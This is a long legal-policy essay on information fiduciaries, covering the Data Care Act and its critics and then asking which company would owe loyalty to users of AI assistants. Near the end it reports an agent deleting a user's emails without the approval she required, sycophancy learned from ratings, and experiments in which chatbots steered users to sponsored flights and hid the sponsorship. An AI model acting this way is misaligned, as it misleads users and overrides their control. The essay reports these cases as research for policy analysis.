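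Balkin's three duties reached Congress in December 2018 in the Data Care Act. PubKGroup reported that 15 Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, introduced the bill. Schatz has reintroduced it several times, once making Balkin's comparison with doctors and lawyers, as Civil Beat reported in *Schatz Reintroduces Bill to Protect Personal Online Data*. Under the latest version, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Data Care Act of 2025*, the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, would write and enforce the detailed rules, state attorneys general could sue, and companies could not use contracts to escape the law.

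The bill's duty of loyalty is much weaker than a trustee's. Modern Action, a site that explains pending legislation, says the bill bans uses of data that seriously harm users or would shock a reasonable person. Under the rule in *Keech*, a trustee must give up even a gain that did the beneficiary no harm, but a company that took a small commission for a slightly longer route would probably comply with the bill.

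Schatz and 12 co-sponsors, none of them Republican, introduced this version on 18 December 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570*. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day and had got no further by September 2026. House Republicans released a bill that would create a national privacy standard and override state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026). If Congress overrode state laws for every company, it could no longer offer this as the main reward for companies that volunteer to become fiduciaries, as Balkin and Zittrain had planned.

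### Duties to shareholders

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, turned many scholars against the idea with *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They agree with Balkin that the big platforms do harm that the law should address, but they doubt that fiduciary duties are the remedy.

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection concerns shareholders. Facebook was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to serve shareholders' interests. A less addictive and less inflammatory Facebook would be better for users but would probably earn less. They found no satisfactory way to reconcile the two interests. They thought putting users first would breach Delaware law. Treating users well might be profitable in the long run, but Facebook's board evidently didn't believe so. Legislators could rewrite corporate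 law, but Balkin and Zittrain had not proposed that. The remaining option was a duty to users that the company could set aside whenever it seriously threatened the company's value, and Khan and Pozen did not see how such a duty could be called fiduciary.

In 2021 Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, published the fullest reply, *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. He says that Khan and Pozen have confused directors' duties with the corporation's. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, whereas under Balkin's proposal the corporation would owe duties to users. Delaware judges expect directors to pursue profit only by lawful means. A director who knowingly makes the company break the law is disloyal to it, even if the breach is profitable. So if the law required Facebook to be loyal to users, its directors' duty to the company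 would require them to make it comply.

Goldman Sachs is his best example. It is a Delaware corporation with its own shareholders, and it manages over $1 trillion for customers to whom it owes fiduciary duties. When the online toy retailer eToys went bankrupt, it sued Goldman over the bank's role in its stock market launch. Goldman would have gained a lot by arguing that its directors' duties to shareholders came first, but it did not argue this, and New York's highest court accepted that the bank could owe eToys a fiduciary duty.

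Tuch adds that courts rarely punish directors for making too little profit. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and for the company's benefit. The famous exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), in which Henry Ford hurt his own case by testifying that his company had made too much money and should share it with the public.

Tuch has the stronger legal argument. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, likewise calls his proposal fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders, although Khan and Pozen had reported that in conversation he assumed those duties would need cutting back. How much of the objection still holds depends on how precisely legislators write the duty. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Pozen says that shareholders will keep coming first unless a reform gives directors "no legal choice". A ban on commissions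 for recommendations meets that condition, but a general instruction to be loyal leaves directors plenty of choice, and they will probably interpret it in the shareholders' favour.

Zittrain's voluntary scheme is more open to objection than a compulsory law would be. Directors would first have to decide whether becoming a fiduciary was good business, and Tuch's point about obeying the law would apply only after they had agreed.

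### Who controls the AI companies

The leading AI companies have unusual owners, which changes how much the shareholder objection matters. Delaware law normally requires directors to serve their own company's shareholders. Judge J. Travis Laster confirmed this in 2024 in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in which a Meta shareholder wanted the company's directors to consider the harm they might do to investors' other holdings. But Laster also pointed out that Delaware law lets a company's founders choose a different arrangement.

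Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has done so. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, and Fortune described its plans in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

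Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. OpenAI has been one since October 2025, when it reorganised under a non-profit foundation that appoints its board. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore put users ahead of profit without having to claim that doing so will be profitable in the long run.

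For these two companies, the objection is now much weaker as a claim about what the law requires. Anthropic's public shareholders could not vote out a board that they thought too kind to users. The remaining pressure is commercial rather than legal, because the company spends so heavily on computing that it needs investors' money, and investors could decline to buy its shares.

Users, however, get no rights from any of this. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance that a public benefit corporation's directors must strike, so a user who received disloyal advice from Claude or ChatGPT could not sue on that basis. Anthropic's structure leaves its trustees and founders free to be loyal to users, but whether they use that freedom well depends largely on their character. Fiduciary duties were supposed to replace a similar reliance on good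 character.

Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of Facebook's votes since before the company went public in 2012, so outside shareholders could never have forced him to build an addictive product, but he built one anyway. This weakens Khan and Pozen's point about shareholders but strengthens their point about how the company makes its money.

### A business that depends on the conflict

Facebook's users pay nothing, and its revenue comes from advertisers, who want users' attention and data. Khan and Pozen argue that fiduciary law does not allow a relationship in which the fiduciary's way of making money fundamentally conflicts with the beneficiary's welfare. They doubt that anyone could resolve this conflict in users' favour without dismantling targeted advertising, a step Balkin has refused to support.

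Tuch replies that a strong temptation is normally the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. Financial conglomerates hold huge amounts of confidential information about clients and have many chances to profit from it, yet they owe fiduciary duties across much of their business. If Facebook can't currently meet the standard, it would have to change. Tuch concedes that a strict duty might force large changes, and asks why Khan and Pozen, who want such changes, would object.

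The annuity studies partly support him, since a fiduciary duty somewhat improved the advice of brokers who were paid by commission. But those brokers at least had customers who paid for a product. The reply also leaves Balkin with two claims that are hard to reconcile. He wrote in 2018 that targeted advertising does not in itself breach the duty, and in 2020 that the duty "will transform existing business models". Both can be true only if much of today's targeting counts as manipulation.

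In *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, Tamara Piety, a law professor at the University of Tulsa, argues that nearly all advertising is manipulative. She describes it as an unregulated experiment on human subjects, in which companies keep whatever works. She sees no workable line between abusive and acceptable advertising, and she thinks Zittrain's payday-loan example shows the faults of a predatory industry but not of the platform's own methods. Her view goes too far, because an advertisement for dog food does a dog owner no obvious harm. But Balkin's definition of manipulation requires harm, and users will seldom be able to show that a particular advertisement or recommendation left them worse off. Traditional fiduciary law avoids this problem by making the fiduciary give up the profit without proof of loss.

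Fiduciary law usually allows conflicts of interest that a client has knowingly accepted, so consent could in principle let companies keep their advertising business. But Khan and Pozen, in their summary *Symposium: A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, cite surveys in which over two-thirds of Facebook users did not know that the company classified their interests and traits, and people can't give informed consent to a practice they have never heard of. If legislators let companies treat a click as consent, the duty will achieve very little, but refusing to do so would demand more of Facebook than the law demands of a lawyer. Balkin chooses the stricter course, which seems right for a service that billions of people use without reading the terms.

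### Doctors and social networks

Khan and Pozen also think that Balkin has chosen the wrong comparison. A doctor applies expert judgment to one patient's problem and needs private information to do it. Facebook gives people access to a communications network, which could run on far less data than Facebook requires from them in exchange. In the interview with Fitch, Pozen adds that patients know less than doctors because medicine is hard to learn, whereas platforms go out of their way to keep users ignorant. He would rather reduce that ignorance directly than ask companies not to abuse it.

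Khan and Pozen prefer to compare platforms to railways and other infrastructure, which governments can require to serve everyone on equal terms, and personal data to pollution, which governments can tax. Both comparisons cover harm to people who are not users, while a company's duty to its customers does not easily extend to someone like a voter who never uses Facebook but is affected by its political advertising.

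Balkin's test was the kind of trust and dependence that a service creates, and he expected the duties to vary with the service. He had never claimed that Facebook was equivalent to a doctor. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who had written about similar ideas before Balkin, complains on his blog TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the notion "far too literally". Solove wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law, not apply that law directly. Tuch adds that the comparison with doctors hardly matters if a legislature imposes the duties, because it can make someone a fiduciary by statute without first proving that they resemble a doctor.

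That is correct about legislative power, but the comparison still affects what the duty means. A judge can work out what loyalty requires of a doctor because everyone knows what a doctor is for. Loyalty is much harder to define for a news feed that mixes family photographs, political arguments and furniture for sale. The objection is strongest against products like this and weaker against the single-answer assistants Zittrain described, which people consult on particular questions and which often need private details to answer well.

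### Whether anyone would enforce it

Piety's more radical doubt is about fiduciary duties themselves. She says reformers should ask how well these duties have controlled company directors before extending them to platforms, and she answers, "Not very well". Courts rarely second-guess a careless decision if the directors took modest steps to inform themselves. They usually allow conflicts of interest that directors disclose and colleagues without a stake approve. Shareholders who sue face many procedural obstacles, and the company or its insurer often pays for whatever goes wrong. Her examples include Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests, although its leaders were supposed to look after the company's long-term interests.

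This is hard to reconcile with Tuch's defence, which relies on the business judgment rule to show that directors need not fear their shareholders. Piety cites the same rule as evidence that fiduciary duties are weak. But the rule protects directors from shareholders who dislike their decisions, and it would not protect a company that broke its own duty to users. Federal and state officials, not shareholders, would enforce the Data Care Act. The misconduct records of American financial advisers are better evidence for Piety, because those advisers owed duties to their customers, and many broke the rules and kept working.

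Tuch answers that strong incentives to cheat would undermine any kind of regulation, and that lawmakers can respond with better detection or heavier penalties. Balkin's 2020 essay proposes a partial version of this. American law protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, and Balkin would give platforms that protection only if they accepted new obligations, including letting government regulators inspect their algorithms. Inspection would help a good deal, since users can't see why a platform showed them one thing and not another.

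### Antitrust and other structural reforms

Even a well-enforced fiduciary duty could do harm if it took the place of a better reform. Khan and Pozen want lawmakers to ask whether a firm such as Google or Facebook "ought to enjoy that kind of power in the first place", as the Open Markets Institute quotes them in *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. They think antitrust action, bans on particular ways of earning revenue, and rules that make it easier to leave a platform deserve serious consideration. Congress could do all this and impose fiduciary duties too, but they fear it would choose the gentler reform and stop there. Pozen notes that Zuckerberg has expressed interest in the fiduciary idea, and thinks this should worry anyone who wants to break up Facebook.

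Balkin says his model does not replace antitrust. Twelve competing Facebooks could all abuse their users' data, and he warns that competition policy alone might worsen some threats to privacy. He also wants platforms to let other companies' applications work with theirs, if those companies accept the same duties.

The fear of displacement was reasonable, but events have given it little support. The federal government brought antitrust cases against Google and Facebook in 2020, while the fiduciary proposal was still popular in Congress. Khan herself ran the Federal Trade Commission for much of the Facebook case, which the agency lost at trial in November 2025. Congress did not pass the Data Care Act, so nobody can know how enacting it would have affected support for stronger measures. The objection is stronger against Zittrain's bargain, which would have removed existing state protections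 from the start. Pozen calls that "a raw deal for the public", and he is right that state attorneys general have done much of the privacy enforcement in the United States.

### Why the idea never became law

During the debate over Khan and Pozen's article, Harold Feld, a lawyer who campaigns on technology policy, observed that no court had yet held anyone to be an information fiduciary under the common law. In the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, he argued that the idea was more useful as a framework for legislation.

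In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), William Marks argues that fiduciary thinking was sound but that digital platforms lacked three things fiduciary law has always required. The first is a defined purpose. A trustee looks after a particular fund for a particular person, so a court can ask whether a decision served that end, whereas people use Facebook for almost anything. The second is meaningful delegation, because users do not ask Facebook to exercise judgment for them as a client asks a lawyer. The third is vulnerability that comes from trust. Users are vulnerable to platforms, but Marks thinks their vulnerability does not come from the kind of trust a patient places in a doctor.

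The diagnosis fits the courts well, since they normally look for an undertaking before they find that someone is a fiduciary. It explains less about Congress, which could have imposed the duties by statute. The Data Care Act may have failed mainly because privacy bills in Congress tend to fail, and Congress had still not passed any general privacy law by the spring of 2026. Marks's account also explains why the argument has revived, because companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and he thinks these can have the features that platforms lacked.

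## Who would owe the duty when the adviser is an AI assistant

Even if AI assistants suit fiduciary law better than social networks did, a court would still have to decide who owes the duty. Nearly all proposals for fiduciary duties in this area would place them on a company, not the software. They differ over which company that should be and what it must do to become a fiduciary. Some would cover any long series of conversations about money or health, while others would apply the duty only once the assistant starts to act for the user, for example by moving money.

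### Why the duty falls on a company

American agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, does not count software as an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes that the drafters limited this statement to the present and cited only one article in support, although other scholars had argued the opposite.

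The practical reasons are stronger. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that nobody could enforce a duty against software, because it has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment. If ChatGPT recommended a fund in return for a $5,000 commission, OpenAI would have the money, so a court would have to order OpenAI to give it up.

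Liability also works partly by deterrence. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that human advisers keep to their duties partly because they could lose their income, reputation or freedom. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as talking, has none of these to lose. A developer could program one to care about its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, quoted by Kolt, thinks this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

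The law gave companies legal personality and assets even though they are not human, so it could in principle do the same for AI. Li (2024) takes this minority view in *Artificial Fiduciaries* and would assign fiduciary responsibilities to AI systems capable of human-like decisions, including robotic advisers and healthcare providers. Rhee (2026) asks in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* what it would take for an AI to manage a business and owe duties to the firm and its owners. The AI would first have to be capable of being a legal person. The owners would then write the duties into a contract, keep some decisions for themselves, monitor the AI and retain the power to remove it. Rhee expects them to monitor it properly because they could be liable to outsiders for what it did.

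Those safeguards suit a firm's owners but would not help a chatbot's users, who can't inspect the system or change how it works. If the law made an assistant a legal person, its developer would still control its training and funding, and could leave it with too little money to compensate anyone. A duty on the software alone would therefore mainly protect the company. Kolt reports that legal scholars have long worried about people using software as a scapegoat in this way.

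Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, explain how to hold a company responsible when nobody there meant any harm. Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. Today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape such a rule by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards, which usually compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Some legal tests depend on a speaker's actual state of mind because a stricter test might deter people from saying useful things, but a program has no liberty of its own to protect. The people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible for what it does.

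Ayres and Balkin's most useful principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty because they replaced a human with an AI. If a bank's pension adviser must put clients first, the bank owes its clients the same duty when a chatbot replaces the adviser. This fits well with fiduciary law, which does not always depend on motive. The trustee in *Keech v Sandford* had to give up his lease whatever his motives were. The principle is less helpful when someone who would never have hired an adviser asks ChatGPT about pensions, because OpenAI has not replaced a human adviser. Marks makes the related criticism that Ayres and Balkin assume some AI systems do fiduciary work without examining when a system's work becomes fiduciary.

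### What turns a company into a fiduciary

Scholars have long asked this question about online services. In *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* (TeachPrivacy), Daniel Solove credits the late Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and users had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship.

In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They treated loyalty as a property that companies should design into a product. A loyal assistant would have as few conflicts of interest as possible, tell the user about any that remained, and put the user's interests first. They wanted to go further than Balkin by changing how companies earn money, so that revenue would depend on people using the assistant and not on what the assistant does for them. A company might include the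 assistant in the price of a phone or charge a subscription.

Aguirre and colleagues were much less definite about the law. They considered voluntary standards, competition, new legislation, consumer protection and contract law, and found new legislation reasonably promising. They left open whether an assistant's creator or its user should be liable when it harms someone. Later authors have tried to identify which facts would make a company a fiduciary.

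Marks would have courts consider how a company designed and marketed its system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. On this view, if a budgeting app told a user that it would look after her retirement, the deployer could owe her a duty even though nobody at the company had written that sentence. The duty would cover only the job the system had in effect taken on, so a company with a medical chatbot would not owe everything that a doctor owes. Marks places systems on a spectrum, from those that companies deliberately market for jobs fiduciaries have traditionally done to those that users credit with authority they were never presented as having.

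Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts from the developer's power over returning users. The developer can change the assistant's behaviour, memory and personality at any time. Users can't inspect the training or protect themselves against these decisions, and they come to rely on the developer as they share information and build habits around the product. Lange accepts that control over someone's important interests does not by itself make the person or company holding it a fiduciary, since employers have such control without being their employees' fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also give an undertaking, and Lange thinks developers do this through design, when they build an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user and so invites reliance.

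Lange treats a company as either a fiduciary or not. The undertaking is stronger if the company built the system for uses such as companionship or sensitive advice, if the system invites users to disclose and customise a lot, and if the company designed it for long, continuous use. A company that passes the threshold owes all the fiduciary duties, although meeting them takes more for a companion app than for an office tool. Lange does not say how strong the undertaking has to be, which is a weakness in a test with a yes-or-no answer. Lange also intends the duties to guide how developers organise themselves, and does not offer them as a basis for individual lawsuits.

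Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, puts more weight on human-like design, arguing that a company that designs a chatbot to behave like an understanding adviser takes on some of an adviser's responsibilities. The duty would bind the companies that design and deploy the chatbot, which is Erickson's best reply to critics who might say that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. That answers the objection, but it doesn't explain why a warm manner should matter so much. A company could escape a test based on manner by making its assistant sound more like an encyclopedia, and still steer its users. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive models tended to be those that gave the most information.

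Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower duty, which would apply only when an AI agent under a company's control acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within the delegated task. They model it on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal law on workplace benefits that makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. If a user told an agent to book a hotel, the company would owe loyalty in choosing the hotel but would not become the user's adviser on everything else. They would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist.

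Kolt also starts from delegation and uses agency law as an "analytic lens" to help explain why delegation calls for loyalty, but does not argue that agency law already governs AI. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to find customers. Nobody could list every method the agent should avoid, so agency law fills the gaps with a general duty to act for the benefit of the person who gave the instruction.

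### Whether courts could act now

Marks thinks courts can start without new legislation, because judges have long found fiduciary relationships in unfamiliar settings by examining the facts. Genasci Smith and colleagues think judge-made law is unlikely to bind developers and deployers. They say an agency relationship requires the person giving the instructions to directly control the agent's actions.

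Their argument is weaker than it looks. The Restatement, in passages Kolt quotes, accepts that such control is always incomplete in practice. Agency is also only one kind of fiduciary relationship. Lange distinguishes relationships that are fiduciary because of their legal category, such as trusteeship, from those that are fiduciary because of how they developed. A court could place an AI company's relationship with its users in the second group without deciding that anyone was an agent.

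Whether courts will do so is harder to predict. A judge could see an AI company as a business trying to make a sale, like the car dealers in the UK Supreme Court's 2025 decision. Legislation would be clearer, but there is little sign of it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would make providers register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid self-serving behaviour "to the detriment of the user". It was still a discussion draft that August.

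### Three users

Suppose a widower talks every evening for a year to a companion app that its developer designed to seem affectionate. A nurse has spent months asking a general assistant about everything from recipes to her pension, and it has stored details of her salary, health and plans. A student asks a chatbot for the state pension age and never returns. The proposed tests would treat these cases roughly as follows.

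| | Marketing, design, presentation and reliance | Undertaking through design | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The widower's companion app | Probably a fiduciary duty, limited to companionship | A fiduciary duty, and a demanding one | No duty, unless the app also carries out tasks |
| The nurse's general assistant | Depends on the topic and what the assistant offered to do | A fiduciary duty | A duty only for tasks it carries out, such as moving her pension |
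| The student's question | Probably no duty | No duty | No duty |

The widower has a great deal to lose. Lange cites De Freitas and colleagues (2024), who found that active users of a companion app rated themselves closer to it than to their closest human friend. After the company changed the companion's behaviour without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in their online community rose about fivefold. None of this would matter under a test based on delegated authority, because the widower has asked the app only to talk.

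It is less obvious what kind of fiduciary the companion's developer would be. The app's nearest human equivalent is a friend, and the law does not normally treat friends as fiduciaries, although Lange cites a scholar who argues that friendship can create such obligations. A court would not have to accept that argument to find a duty, because a company that can rewrite the companion's personality overnight has a power over the widower that no friend has.

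The tests differ most in the nurse's case. Lange says that a general assistant meets all three conditions for a strong undertaking once someone has used it for months, customised it and entrusted it with personal information. The company would then be a fiduciary in all the assistant's dealings with that person. Under Marks's test, the duty would cover only what the assistant had in effect undertaken, so it might apply when the assistant recommended a particular pension but not when it suggested a recipe.

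Under the Stanford proposal, the duty would depend on whether the assistant or the user carries out the transaction. Suppose the assistant persuades the nurse to move her pension into a fund that pays the company a commission. The company would owe her loyalty if she told the assistant to make the transfer, but not if she followed its advice and made the transfer herself, though she would lose the same amount either way. American investment advisers, by contrast, already owe a fiduciary duty for their recommendations even when the client makes the final decision. Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote about agents and were not trying to regulate every chatbot, but a duty that applies only when the assistant acts leaves out most persuasion.

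Their narrowness has an advantage, because a judge can say what loyalty requires in booking a hotel. A general assistant, like Facebook, has no clearly defined purpose. Marks's topic-by-topic duty seems the best compromise, since it gives the judge a purpose against which to assess loyalty and still covers advice. However, the nurse would not know when the company had to put her first. Clients of American advisers who also act as brokers have the same problem. Lawmakers could reduce the confusion by presuming that the duty applies to any personal recommendation about money, health or law.

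The student is the easiest case, but mainly because the question was so simple. A lawyer owes a client loyalty even in a single consultation, and one short conversation shifted political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If the student had asked a chatbot marketed as a pension adviser which fund to buy, one answer could have harmed them. Marks's test could cover that conversation, but Lange's argument probably would not, because Lange restricts it to extended use.

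A company that owes no fiduciary duty may still owe a lesser duty of reasonable care. If a chatbot falsely states that someone committed crimes, Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a badly designed product and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable care. Similar reasoning might apply if the student lost money by relying on the wrong pension age. The company would then have to take reasonable care over accuracy, but it would not have to put the student's interests ahead of its own.

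### When one company trains the model and another offers it

Suppose the nurse's bank offers her a pension chatbot built on another company's model. Marks would hold the bank responsible because it deployed the chatbot. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place duties on both companies. Lange would divide the duties according to who controls what, and the companies would share duties where they share control. The developer would owe loyalty in deciding what to optimise the model for, and whichever company monitors and updates the chatbot would owe care and good faith in doing so.

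Placing the duty on the bank is simplest for the nurse, because she knows who the bank is and has a contract with it. Cheong and colleagues note that users have no contract with most of the companies that shape an agent's behaviour. But suppose the developer had trained the model to favour funds run by a business partner, which paid the developer for each sale. The bank would have earned nothing from this and might not know about it, so it would have no improper profit to hand over, while the developer that did profit would owe no duty. To restrain self-interest, the law has to bind whichever company stands to gain, which here means binding the developer as well as the bank.

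Ayres and Balkin compare the companies behind an AI assistant to businesses that jointly make a consumer product. One might train the basic model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public, and each would owe a duty that depended on its role. Dividing duties this way works well when one company clearly caused the problem, but less well when the problem comes from combining one company's model with another's instructions, since models can respond differently to the same instruction. For example, a bank could write an instruction that looks harmless and get biased advice from a model that the developer had tested only under other instructions.

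Kolt suggests dividing liability by asking which company was best able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. That seems more workable than asking who was to blame, because each company could blame the other or the system's autonomy. It also avoids a bad incentive in ordinary agency law, where people tend to be less liable for agents they control less. Under that rule, as Oliver warned, a company could escape liability by making no effort to control its AI. The bank could have tested the chatbot before customers used it, and the developer could have told the bank which instructions it had not tested, so both might have to pay under Kolt's approach.

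Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that an agent cannot give any one user undivided loyalty because trainers, hosts, deployers and users all influence it. They add that an agent could be dangerous if it ignored its developer's safety rules to serve its user. This is a good reason not to demand loyalty from the software, but a weaker objection to a duty on companies. Such a duty could forbid a developer to profit at users' expense and still allow it to refuse to help with a crime. Cheong and colleagues look to laws that give each company its own obligations, such as the European Union's AI Act, for a way to divide that duty.

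### Disclaimers in the terms of service

A company could most easily respond to any of these tests by stating in its terms of service that it is not the user's adviser. Marks would not let standard terms remove the duty, since the company would otherwise gain the trust people place in a fiduciary without accepting the responsibility. Lange says the law typically holds people to an undertaking even when they deny it in their contract.

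The law is less settled than that suggests. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Lange cites as opponents, think fiduciary duties are just the contract terms the parties would have agreed on if they had discussed the matter. On that view, the parties can presumably agree to different terms. In *Hospital Products v United States Surgical* (1984), a dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers, Justice Anthony Mason of Australia's High Court wrote that a fiduciary relationship has to fit the terms of the parties' contract. A judge would therefore probably give a disclaimer some weight, particularly if the user had seen it.

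It should matter a great deal whether the product behaves as its disclaimer says. If an assistant tells the nurse that it can explain how pensions work but will not recommend one, and keeps to that, its deployer has limited what it undertook. That limit would count under Marks's test because the test covers how the system presents itself. A company has not limited its undertaking if it puts the same words in its terms but its assistant confidently recommends a fund. A warning at sign-up would also do little to protect people. Lange points out, in discussing assistants that flatter their users, that people forget such warnings or assume that the current conversation is an exception.

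Companies could also change what they sell. Kolt worries that if specialised agents are held to a higher legal standard, OpenAI and Google may leave them to smaller companies whose products are less safe. A test based only on marketing would have a similar effect, because companies would avoid the word "adviser" and sell general assistants that people used for advice anyway. Marks guards against this by considering how people actually rely on the system. But reliance can't be enough by itself, or a company that sells a horoscope generator could become a fiduciary because someone used it to plan their retirement. Lange's condition that the user must reasonably rely on the undertaking would exclude that case.

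### Models that users run themselves

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Lange sets aside the question of whether the duty for these open-weight models would fall on the original developer, the person running the model or nobody. The Stanford proposal covers only agents under a company's control, so people who run a model entirely on their own would normally have no fiduciary.

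Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't read the conversations, change that copy's behaviour or revise its instructions. In most cases, the developer therefore seems closer to someone who has written a guide to investing than to an adviser with a client.

The developer did control the training, though, and could have used that control to make the model favour certain products. Lange's principle that whoever sets the training objectives owes users loyalty in setting them would seem to cover that decision, even though the developer's control ended later. This narrow duty would forbid the developer to build in a hidden bias for its own benefit, but would not require it to monitor people it cannot observe. Courts might hesitate to find an undertaking to strangers who downloaded the model. If the bias caused harm, a claim for careless design, of the kind Ayres and Balkin describe,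 would probably have a better chance.

The gap also doesn't cover every download of an open-weight model. If a start-up runs such a model on its own servers and sells access to it as a pension adviser, the start-up is an ordinary deployer, and any of the tests can apply to it. The same is true of a financial adviser who runs the model in the office and passes its recommendations to clients.

A duty of loyalty would not solve every problem with such software. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. Nothing in her report suggests that anyone profited from the deletions, so a ban on self-dealing would not have helped her. She would have to complain of a breach of the duty of care, and Genasci Smith and colleagues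 say that OpenClaw's makers designed it without safety guardrails.

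## Conflicts of interest in AI assistants and what loyalty would require

Nobody profited when the OpenClaw agent deleted those emails, but companies can often profit from what an assistant recommends. A hotel might pay a commission on each booking, or an advertiser might pay to appear beside an answer. A duty of loyalty has to cover every stage at which such payments can affect what the assistant says, including some long before the user asks anything.

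### How a company's interest gets into an answer

Conflicts of interest can arise as early as training, when developers usually rely partly on people's ratings of the assistant's answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the model learns to flatter them, which is called sycophancy. Lange points out that this happens however the company makes its money. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a further reason to train the model this way.

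After training, a deployer can add a commercial preference to the system prompt. This takes one sentence and no technical skill.

Many assistants also search the web or a database before they answer, and whoever controls the search decides which products the model can consider. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, notes that an assistant's sources depend on its company's licensing deals with publishers. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment that combined planted sources with hidden instructions to present the evidence misleadingly. People's decisions became up to 50 percentage points less accurate, and AI agents' decisions up to 28. These are the largest drops in an artificial task, so they show what manipulation can do rather than its typical effect.

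The assistant's questions can favour a product too, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explains. Suppose a hotel that pays commission has a good gym but noisy rooms. The assistant asks whether the traveller wants a gym and never mentions noise. The traveller says yes, and a ranking program that has no information about commissions picks the noisy hotel. The paper tested the idea only on simulated shoppers, but the possibility means that a company can't prove its loyalty just by keeping commission data out of the final ranking.

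Paid placement is the easiest of these methods to see. The company sells a labelled space next to the answer, or inside it.

### Three things a developer can measure

Lange separates measures of how much an assistant benefits its users from measures of their satisfaction and engagement. Suppose someone asks for help with a tax return. The benefit is a correct return, satisfaction is the rating the user gives the answer, and engagement is how long the user stayed or whether they came back the next day.

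A developer that optimises for users' benefit is doing what loyalty requires. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute for benefit, because people can be pleased with a wrong answer. Lange treats relying on satisfaction as a matter of competence, which falls under the duty of care. Relying on it becomes disloyal if the developer knows that flattery earns higher ratings and doesn't correct for this because doing so would reduce engagement.

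Only engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest in the strict sense, because they give the developer its own stake in how the assistant behaves. On Lange's account, the developer is then in breach even if every answer was good, which is as strict as the rule in *Keech v Sandford*. Erickson, however, would let companies pursue engagement as long as they put users' interests first. That would be hard to check, since a company can always say that people came back because the assistant was useful.

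### Whether models steer users toward sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models play a travel-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, each model to favour certain airlines that paid commission. The model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

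On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. That gap could be reasonable if richer travellers care less about money. But the researchers picked the sponsors at random, so the airlines' quality can't explain why models recommended the expensive flight so often overall. The size of the commission, from 1% to 20%, made no consistent difference, so a law that only capped commissions would probably not have reduced this steering much.

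In another test, the user asked to book a specific flight that was not sponsored, and every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. A rule against lying would not have prohibited this, so the assistant would also need to owe the user duties of loyalty and candour.

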